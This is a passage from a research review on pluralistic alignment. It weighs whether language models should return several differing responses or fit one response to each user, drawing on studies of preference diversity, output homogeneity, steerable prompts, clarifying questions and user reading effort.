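Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried VPO with preference scores, and it did not help. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model that rates responses for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. With one attempt, VPO scored 0.700, the same as the untrained model and below GRPO's 0.741. With fifty attempts, VPO scored 0.776 and GRPO scored 0.779. The five ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 among VPO's responses, so different weights almost always favoured the same response.

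This does not show that users agree, because all five ratings come from one reward model, and none of them represents a user who wants a blunter or shorter answer. The paper mentions simulated users with different personalities as another possible source of scores, but its experiments don't use them.

Work on creative writing avoids the problem by rewarding variety itself. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes variety the main goal and treats quality as a minimum requirement. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains on groups of six responses to the same prompt with a reward that combines variety and quality. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that its method for role-play produced 30% more clusters of distinct responses than GRPO. But variety is a poor stand-in for disagreement among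 users. In the 60/40 population, a response C that nobody wants would add as much variety to a set as B does.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, come closer to disputes about values by training a model to describe several defensible views of a situation within one response. The main reward is the share of views on a reference list that the response covers. A smaller model matches the response's views to those on the list by similarity of meaning. Each view in the response can match only one on the list, so repeating a popular view in other words earns nothing extra. A second reward favours responses whose views differ from one another.

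A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.7 for coverage after training. Before training, it scored 27.2 when prompted for several perspectives. A machine generated the reference views and people then reviewed them, so the score measures agreement with a list of plausible opinions. It doesn't show whether people who hold those opinions would recognise them in the response or prefer it to a rival's. The model also puts all the views in one text, so the user can't choose between separate responses.

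*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) includes the experiment that most closely matches a population with different tastes. Its method, ROSA, trains independent samples to do well together under several possible reward functions. The experiment used four functions for mathematics problems, each rewarding a correct solution only if its length fell in a certain range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. The functions resemble four groups of users who all want the right answer but at different lengths.

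A developer could replace these functions with models of what real groups of users prefer, but would need to know how large each group is. The length experiment weights its four functions equally, and VPO draws its weights evenly from all possibilities, so answers that suit 1% of users could take up as much of a short list as answers that suit half of them.

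## Fitting the single response to the user instead

The earlier limits on a single response apply when the model has no information about the user. In the earlier population where every ranking of 1,000 responses was equally common, a set of three almost never contained a user's favourite. A policy given each user's ranking could return that user's favourite as its only response.

Nobody has such complete knowledge, but a rough guess may be enough. Suppose there are ten equally common types of user, and each type wants a different response. A fixed set of three responses satisfies 30% of users. A policy that returns one response and predicts the user's type correctly 40% of the time satisfies 40%, and gives the user less to read. With only two types, however, a set of two satisfies everyone, and a single response could match that only if the prediction were always correct.

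Asking the user questions can be more efficient than returning a set, since three yes-or-no questions can tell eight types of user apart, while a set would need eight responses to cover them. Tastes also carry over from one request to the next. Someone who wanted a short answer about sleep may want one about tax too, but a product that always returns a set makes them choose again every time.

A developer can tell the model what the user wants, train it to find out during the conversation, or have it put several views into one response. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named the first approach steerable pluralism and the third Overton pluralism.

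### Writing preferences into the prompt

A steerable model receives the request together with an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response should faithfully reflect that attribute. One way to describe a user is with a preference vector, which gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt. The prompt opens with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and the user's request.

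In training, a separate reward model scores each response on each objective, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, as in VPO. But here the model takes these weights as input and writes one response to suit them. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the trained model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

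The developer still has to choose which weights to use in training. Lee and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive setting, α, for each objective. With two objectives and both settings at 1, every split of the weight is equally likely. Each objective gets between 25% and 75% of the weight in about 90% of draws when both settings are 5, but in only a third of draws when both are 0.5.

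No fixed choice worked well everywhere. Among three that Lee and colleagues tried, the settings that favour balanced weights did best when harmlessness competed with helpfulness and worst when humour did. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution during training. In each round, the model first answers eight prompts with randomly drawn weights, and each setting changes to

α × exp(−η × g)

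where g estimates how much the average score would rise if α increased, and η sets the step size. If the model does badly when humour has a high weight, g is negative for humour, so its setting rises and such weights become more common. If balanced weights cause the trouble, both settings rise and the draws move towards the middle. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

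Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, with two sets of assistant prompts and a summarisation task. MAESTRO achieved the best or nearly the best trade-offs on most tasks. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven balances and at least 18 for the other methods. MAESTRO also did better than the other methods when reward models not used in training scored the responses. No people rated the responses, so the experiment shows that the model can follow a stated balance, but not that users were happier with the result.

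The weighted sum has the same problem as in VPO. A user who gives brevity and detail equal weight probably wants a medium-length answer, but even perfect training could push the model towards a very short or very detailed one.

The larger difficulty is getting the weights. Few people could say whether they want 80% or 60% helpfulness, and a user may care about something the developer didn't list. The developer would also have to limit which weights users can choose, because letting a user set harmlessness to zero would defeat the purpose of giving everyone the same answer on safety.

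A system can instead infer preferences from what it knows about the user. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad groups risks stereotyping, and members of a group often disagree. Descriptions of a person's own values seem to work better. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which such descriptions predicted people's ratings more effectively than demographics did. But someone has to obtain the description first. A new user has no history to draw one from, and a long history of requests can reveal illness, debt or political views. The system could also learn a new user's taste by showing them pairs of candidate responses, but then the user has to choose between responses, which a fitted response was supposed to avoid.

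An assistant can infer something true about a user and still misjudge what they want. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether we should fear death. A personalised assistant infers that the user is stressed and offers techniques for calming down. The user may well be stressed but still want to discuss the philosophical question. Some evidence also suggests that models narrow their answers to fit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared model responses with the views people expressed in open discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those views once a user revealed their own belief.

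### Finding out during the conversation

A model can ask a clarifying question without any stored history of the user. One question would settle whether the person who cannot sleep wants a quick tip or a full plan, but this only works if users know the answer. Someone who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" may not know which tone they want until they see an example.

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models for such cases with simulated users. Each user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. A user might at first know only that a poem should include an animal. If the model writes a draft about a dog, the user may realise that they want a pet, and can then ask for a different kind. The wish for a cat is further down the tree and becomes available once the user has discovered the wish for a pet.

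A second language model plays the user and judges which wishes each response discovers. A response discovers a wish by satisfying it or asking about it specifically, and near misses also count. The reward for each turn is the number of newly discovered wishes, minus a penalty of up to one point for excessive length. Kim and colleagues sampled several responses at each turn, fine-tuned the model on the best ones, and then trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse responses.

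In simulated creative-writing conversations, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way uncovered 44% of the wishes that separated the models under comparison. The untrained model uncovered 35%, or 39% when instructed to help users discover what they wanted. Similar instructions made a Llama model worse in all three domains, mainly because it asked questions the simulated users could not answer.

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of these three Qwen models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, that is 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model led the untrained one by one person.

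The ratings during the conversation are a little more informative. After three turns, users of the trained model were already more satisfied than the other groups, which caught up only partly and later. Kim and colleagues also report that these users were more satisfied with their finished texts. They took about as long as the other groups or less, and their times varied less. But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study cannot show how early people would otherwise have stopped.

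DiscoverLLM also overlaps with returning several responses, because its trained model can offer the user several options. In one of the simulated conversations, the user was vaguely unhappy with a story about a fugitive executive. The untrained model made small revisions to the same draft, while the trained model offered three different directions, one of which helped the user settle on a cyberpunk setting. Some participants in the study found the options "overwhelming", and users might find a set of complete responses overwhelming too. Still, short options are quicker to read than three full stories, and the model can go back to a single draft once the user has chosen.

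The extra turns seem worthwhile for an essay, but probably not for a quick question. They can also require the user to disclose more. Kim and colleagues told participants to leave out identifying details and let them invent facts, which is harder for someone who wants help with an essay about their own life.

The training also assumes that users already have hidden preferences for the model to uncover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people form their preferences entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. A high rating could therefore mean either that the model found what the user already wanted or that the user adopted the model's taste.

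### Putting several views into one response

The third approach requires no information about the user. Sorensen and colleagues borrow the term Overton window from politics, where it means the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. For a language model, the window contains all reasonable answers to a request, meaning those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant part of the population supports. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes or combines all of them. Ordinary training may already push models in this direction. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that aligned models tend to write longer responses that cover the content of several samples from the model before alignment.

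Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how well such responses work for people with different views. They surveyed 1,208 Americans using 60 questions on politics, values and everyday life, and gave each person three of them. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people by their votes, and a group's view counted as covered if its members rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

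On average, a response covered 39% of the views on a question. The best model, DeepSeek V3, reached about 42%. On gun control, where the algorithm found six views, seven of the eight models covered none and the eighth covered two. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Weighting each view by the number of people who held it raised the average to 48%. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat that, narrowly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether a response represents the view they share, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

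The share of views covered rose to 69% when counting those covered by at least one of the eight models. This is some evidence for returning several responses, because a user who could choose among all eight would be much more likely to find their view represented. The 69% figure probably overstates the gain, though. Each question had only about 60 participants, and some groups contained a single person, so eight responses had eight chances to pass the threshold partly by luck. The responses also came from eight different models, and samples from one model may differ less.

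Coverage alone would reward a response for listing as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore pairs it with validity, the share of the views in the response that people hold. If people hold six views and a response lists ten, five of which match, coverage is 83% but validity is 50%. Training that rewards coverage, as Fu and colleagues' main reward does, also needs some check on validity, or the model may invent positions or give a fringe view the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggle to do this accurately.

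A user may see their view in a response and still prefer a different one, for example because they wanted a recommendation rather than a survey of opinions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about representation, so their scores don't measure how often users would prefer one response to another. Ye and colleagues argue that a list of views often leaves the reader unsure why the views differ. Their system shows the decisions behind an answer, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition, and lets the user change them. The 15 participants in their study said this helped them to explore, but they all used the new system after a standard one, so the extra time may explain part of the benefit.

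Combining the options for a poem or a letter can produce something that nobody wants. A user who asks for a condolence letter may want three formal sentences or a page of shared memories. A letter that alternates between the two would suit neither preference, and the user couldn't send a letter that explains both approaches. The response could contain two complete letters, but the user would then have to read both and pick one, just as if the model had returned two responses.

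## First disagreement: do more samples bring different responses?

Returning two condolence letters helps only if users differ in which one they want and the model writes two letters that really differ. Cai and Zheng's theorems take users' preferences as given, and their proof shows that an NLHF policy may return the same response on every draw. How often users and responses differ in practice has to be measured.

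### How much users disagree

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person scored five responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and in 85% of cases their scores were not all the same.

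That is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. Suppose three raters hold the same opinion, but each records it correctly only half the time and otherwise picks the score one point above or below. Their scores would still differ 84% of the time. The differences between groups are more informative, because random errors should average out. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Even so, people within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

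Rating one response for toxicity is also different from choosing between two. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 25 people for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. People often disagreed, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Reward models matched human judgments less closely on the pairs that people disagreed about, so training may favour one response even when users have no shared preference.

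OpenAI's researchers chose more contentious requests. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and rated or wrote criteria for a good one. The researchers turned these criteria into a score and tested it on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The score matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, but an individual's choice in only slightly more than 60%. An earlier survey, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), found that over 1,000 people largely agreed with the company's written rules for its models, so people can apparently agree on the rules and still rank the responses differently.

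### Taste or noise

A 60/40 split between two responses can come from lasting differences in taste or from random choices around a shared opinion (see the first section). Researchers could tell these apart by asking the same people again. With lasting differences, everybody would repeat their choice, but with random choices only 52% would. The figures above come from asking each person once, so they cannot be used to separate lasting differences from random choices.

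A person's choices across several prompts offer a partial substitute. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was a model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the prompts contrasted either traditional with secular values or economic and physical security with self-expression.

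The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, the average person scored close to the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Some of that spread is probably noise. With about seven prompts per contrast, someone who picked at random would score at least 0.2 from the middle a quarter of the time.

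The reasons people give suggest that at least some of the disagreement is real. When CoVal participants considered a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model leave out religious commentary, and another was that it include relevant Islamic context. No single response can satisfy both, and neither criterion looks like the result of inattention. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, who explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could look for the prompts on which people disagree.

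Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, say such disagreements are often substantive, but give no data. They propose learning a collection of reward functions that favour each response in a pair in the same proportions as the annotators do. But if 40% of annotators picked a response by mistake, 40% of the reward functions would favour it, and the model would offer a choice that nobody wants.

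### How alike repeated samples are

By 2024, Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF makes outputs less varied than fine-tuning on example answers does. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites this result in its account of repetitive stories. It also cites an analysis by Liu in which 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all had the same meaning after preference training. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so users often should get answers with a single meaning.

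Poems are a better test. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at each stage of its training. Each poem was converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and variety was calculated as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. Variety fell from 45.4% before fine-tuning to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8% after DPO.

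Most of that loss came before preference training, whereas Liu found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) suggests that such results conflict because fine-tuned models can be either less or more varied than the text they should imitate, depending on the model and the data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame part of the loss on the annotators. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, and found that people rated the more typical response as more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a model without fine-tuning. If rewards include a bonus of this kind with strength α, the RLHF solution from the first section becomes

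new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward / β)

Suppose two responses are equally good but the starting model writes one twice as often. Training makes the more common one four times as likely as the other if α equals β, and 64 times as likely if α is five times β. A model can therefore lose variety even if users have no real preference between the responses. But typical text may also be clearer, in which case part of the bonus reflects quality.

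*Artificial Hivemind* made the problem widely known. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared their embeddings. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models added little variety, since responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced identical mottos for a social media page.

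Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt score as similar on this measure. Jiang and colleagues compared such pairs only with pairs of answers to different prompts, which score about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues picked out answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw figures suggest.

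Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. At that rate, a user who wants anything other than a river has a 15% chance of getting it with one sample, 28% with two and 38% with three. The chances with two or three samples are lower if some models return a river more often than others, because extra samples from those models add little. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so the chances should be better for most requests.

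Nobody knows whether people would give much more varied answers, since the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. A human baseline matters more for judging whether AI narrows culture than for deciding whether to ask for another sample, because the user will probably get a river however people would have answered.

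*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements. It uses the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different responses in a pool, and counts only responses whose quality is at least 95% of the model's usual average. On open-ended chat requests, 128 ordinary samples from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 2.4.

This score also depends on how similarity is measured. If every pair among 128 responses had a similarity of 0.7, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, the Vendi score would be only about 8, though that is still far above 2.4. Better models don't solve the problem by themselves. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, models that followed instructions better tended to produce less varied ordinary samples on chat requests.

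### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to choose each token more randomly. A sampling temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 2, a token that was 99 times as likely as its rival becomes about 10 times as likely. But a different word often leads to the same idea, and a bad choice of word can ruin the text.

Geng and colleagues tested higher temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B. With the temperature at 3 and sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens, the Vendi score rose from 2.4 to 3.3 for chat but fell from 5.3 to 3.1 for stories. With the temperature at 5 and sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, the score for stories was 0.03 because almost no stories passed the quality threshold.

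Milder changes to sampling are safer but add little variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent link between temperature and the range of values in the responses. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, at a temperature of 2. This reduced near-copies, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) starts from the observation that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety.

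### Asking for a list

A model can also list several answers without special training. Verbalized sampling asks for several responses in one message, typically five, with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, whereas asking for a distribution of jokes produces variety closer to that of the original training text.

One example used a prompt for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary samples were all about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in a nightclub.

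Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting. After DPO, Tulu's poems kept a variety of about 30%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary samples. People also judged pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
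| Plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| List with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. Geng and colleagues later found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling, perhaps because they tuned the length of the lists and generated far more responses. The probabilities may therefore matter less than having the model write the answers together.

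Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. When the model reasoned first, quality didn't fall, and in the larger models it improved. These tests used models from 2025, and another model judged quality.

### Making the candidates differ on purpose

A developer can also tell the model how the responses should differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" without naming any value. Compared with ordinary sets of four, the share of sets that included a response with traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included one emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. The survey had shown that many people prefer such responses, so these figures come closer than an embedding score to measuring what users would gain.

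The default responses matched only 41% of people's positions in English. A model trained on comparisons between such responses can't learn what the other people want. For example, some users who are struggling with a loss might like a reply that draws on their faith, but comparisons can't reveal this if every candidate is secular. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models towards a particular value on ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models barely beat the originals at expressing it. Models trained on deliberately varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

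Gacha Decoding, Geng and colleagues' method, makes the choices one at a time. For a story about a dog, the model first decides which features to vary, such as the setting and the dog's role. It lists several settings, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists roles that suit that setting, and the generator picks again. This continues until the plan is complete, and then the model writes the story. Ye and colleagues' system also branches at each decision, but the user makes the choice.

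The dice are necessary because models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's model from May 2026, pick from its own lists, the Vendi score for 128 chat responses fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

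With 256 responses per request, Gacha Decoding made Opus 4.8's chat responses about seven times as varied as ordinary samples. About 55 of its responses were as varied as 256 from plain lists. It also worked better in models that followed instructions better, whereas ordinary sampling often did worse in those models. But these gains are for large pools, and a user who sees three responses would notice a smaller difference. A model judged the quality of the chat responses and stories, so the tests don't show whether people liked the more unusual ones.

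Gacha Decoding turns a model into a more varied single-output policy, which suits repeated sampling, while a list comes from a multi-output policy. Neither is designed to produce the probabilities that Cai and Zheng's theorems require. The dice give every listed option the same chance, whether 40% of users want it or 1%.

Simpler changes to the prompt help less reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. They did not test the quality of the responses. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different languages broadens the cultural knowledge and values in its answers.

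### Where a second or third response helps

Open-ended requests are common. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short English requests from real conversations. About three quarters of those it classified had more than one good answer, and 58% of these open-ended requests were for creative writing. But users don't always care which good answer they get. Someone who asks for the name of a US state and gets Texas has little reason to want Ohio instead.

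The gain is likely to be large when a request leaves open something users feel strongly about and the model's default response settles it for them. Examples include comfort after a death, advice that depends on religion or family values, and the premise of a story. The second response has to differ on that point, which usually requires a list or a deliberate plan. If users fall into two camps, one well-chosen alternative provides most of the benefit. Story premises and slogans divide people in more ways, so a third or fourth response may still be useful.

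For the same requests, sampling again from an unchanged model will often bring only a small gain, as in the river example. The gain is probably also small when people want the same content and differ only mildly about wording, as in a routine email.

Differences in taste are no reason to return a second response when a question has one correct answer, such as who the South African president is, or when the user has already specified everything they care about.

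## Second disagreement: do users gain from choosing?

Even if two responses differ in a way users care about, they still have to read both and pick one. The theorems assume that users do this without effort or mistakes. In practice, how accurate their choices must be for them to benefit depends on how evenly opinion is split.

A model that always returns A satisfies 60% of the 60/40 population. If it returns both A and B, and each user picks the response they prefer with probability c, it satisfies a share c of users. Returning both therefore satisfies more users than returning A alone only if c is above 60%. With a 90/10 split, c would have to be above 90%.

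The order of the responses can lower this bar. If A comes first and users who don't want to compare take it, the pair satisfies at least as many people as A alone. For example, when half of all users compare carefully, 80% get what they prefer. But comparing still takes time, and careless users may take the longest response instead of the first.

### Writing with suggestions

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) measured the drawbacks of extra options and how often people use them. Each of 156 people wrote four short emails, one without suggestions and the others with one, three and six at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words, listed below the cursor whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second.

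| Suggestions in the list | Time per email | Time to pick a suggestion | Lists from which the writer used a suggestion | Accepted suggestions that the writer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19% | 18% |

The emails averaged only 46 words, so the extra minute with six suggestions was a lot of added time. The differences in writing time between zero, one and three suggestions were small enough that they could be due to chance.

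In return, writers found a usable phrase more often and edited it less. The gain was still smaller than the Plackett–Luce formula would predict if ignoring the list counts as one more option and every suggestion is as attractive as the single one. Under those assumptions, acceptance should rise from 10% to 25% with three suggestions and 40% with six. One likely reason is that the system listed the most probable phrases without trying to make them different from one another. People who already knew what to type may also have ignored lists of any length.

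In lists of six, people picked the first suggestion 5.8% of the time and the last 1.6%. They may have stopped reading early, but the first suggestion also had the highest probability under the model, so it may simply have been better.

Non-native English speakers gained more from the longer lists. Among all participants, 22% mentioned liking the inspiration, and 5% complained of distraction. Three suggestions seemed "just right" to 62%, compared with 44% for six and 34% for one. These results cover speed and use, but not whether the finished emails were better. Some of the emails became blander. In birthday emails, phrases with the word "lovely" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions, while variants of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when people wrote with suggestions.

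The model was GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, so the acceptance rates are out of date. The time people need to read a list has probably changed much less.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) used much newer models in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They analysed essays by 247 people, who each had about five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five to write a creative one. One group wrote alone, another had help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third had help from both. The assistants commented on the draft in messages of at most 50 words.

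One assistant raised the quality of the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and two raised it by 0.23, a difference that could easily be chance. People with one assistant had slightly more similar ideas to each other (0.748 on a measure of similarity) than people who wrote alone (0.735). People with two assistants scored 0.737, and the difference in similarity between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance.

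People with two assistants most often felt overwhelmed or confused, and they found the support less helpful than people with one did. One participant was distracted by comments popping up beside the essay from one assistant and then the other. But people with two assistants were more confident about writing alone afterwards than people with one.

The two assistants also had different jobs. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. For the creative essay, the first focused on imagination and voice, and the second on structure and craft. Kumar and colleagues had no group with two assistants in the same role, so they cannot separate the effect of adding a second assistant from the effect of specialisation. GPT-5.2 also scored the essays it had helped some people write, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

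The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about whether users gain from choosing between complete responses. The main possible benefit, more varied ideas across a group, also matters more to a teacher reading thirty essays than to a student writing one.

### Nine or ten responses at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, compared one complete response with ten. They recruited 19 people from a university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each one of four questions. Everyone saw answers from GPT-4, now an old model, in three formats: a single response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about workload, trust in the model and how human it seemed.

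Swoopes and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the three. This is weak evidence that ten responses are as easy to handle as one, because 19 people are too few to reveal a moderate difference. Swoopes and colleagues also suspect that some participants did not engage closely with all ten. Each person considered the same question in every format, so they had already seen possible answers by the second or third format.

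The interviews are more informative. Several people checked the ten responses against each other. One said that conflicting answers to a logic puzzle showed that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", and that a single answer would have seemed more trustworthy. Another, who asked who invented the light bulb, took differences between the answers as a sign that the model knew a lot. People who asked for advice on work-life balance were also divided. One liked being able to find something they approved of, and another was bothered by the conflicting advice.

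Unlike the participants in that study, the 24 graduate students in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) had to choose a response to use. They looked at nine rewrites of an email, such as a request for a recommendation letter, and had up to three minutes to pick the one closest to what they would send, then two minutes to edit it. Everyone rated their final email above 5 on a scale where 7 meant they would definitely send it. But no one received just one rewrite, so the result doesn't show that the other eight were worth reading.

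Gero and colleagues mainly tested whether a better display would help. With nine emails, a grid with highlighted similarities and differences made no clear difference compared with a plain list. Some people liked seeing all nine together, but one said it was "too much information". When the same people compared 50 responses from two models, the grid helped them find more differences, and they strongly preferred it.

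Other work also suggests that the display matters when people handle many versions. *ABScribe* (Reza, Dushniku and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor that keeps alternative versions of a passage in the same place, so writers can switch between them by hovering over a button. Twelve writers reported a much lower workload with it than with an ordinary editor and a GPT-4 chat window. *LLMartini* (2025) describes a tool that compares and merges the outputs of several models. Its users rated their workload at 41 out of 100, compared with 60 for the baseline, though some went back to the original responses because merging had lost information.

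Both experiments compared ways of working with several versions. A writer who revises a passage many times may need a tool for this, but someone who wants one answer to a question probably doesn't.

### Reading time and choice overload

Brysbaert's 2019 review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* put the average speed for silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 300-word response takes about 76 seconds to read, and two more of the same length add about two and a half minutes. Many people will skim, which saves time but makes it easier to miss the difference between the responses that matters.

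The extra reading seems minor when a user wants a wedding speech, but excessive when the question is how to boil eggs. It depends on the length of the responses as much as their number, since three responses of 100 words take no longer to read than one of 300. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) notes that models already tend to write long, comprehensive answers, partly because training on human preferences rewards length, and that users must work to filter out what they need. It offers this as background and does not measure the effort.

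A product can also keep the second response behind a button. In the 60/40 population, reading two 300-word responses takes every careful reader about two and a half minutes. If everyone sees A first and only those who dislike it open B, the average falls to 1 minute and 46 seconds, and the same people end up satisfied. However, this assumes that users can tell from A alone that they would prefer something else. For example, someone who asks for a condolence letter may send the first one because they haven't seen a better one.

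Besides taking longer to read, several responses could cause choice overload, psychologists' term for cases in which extra options make people less satisfied or less likely to choose at all. In the best-known experiment, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

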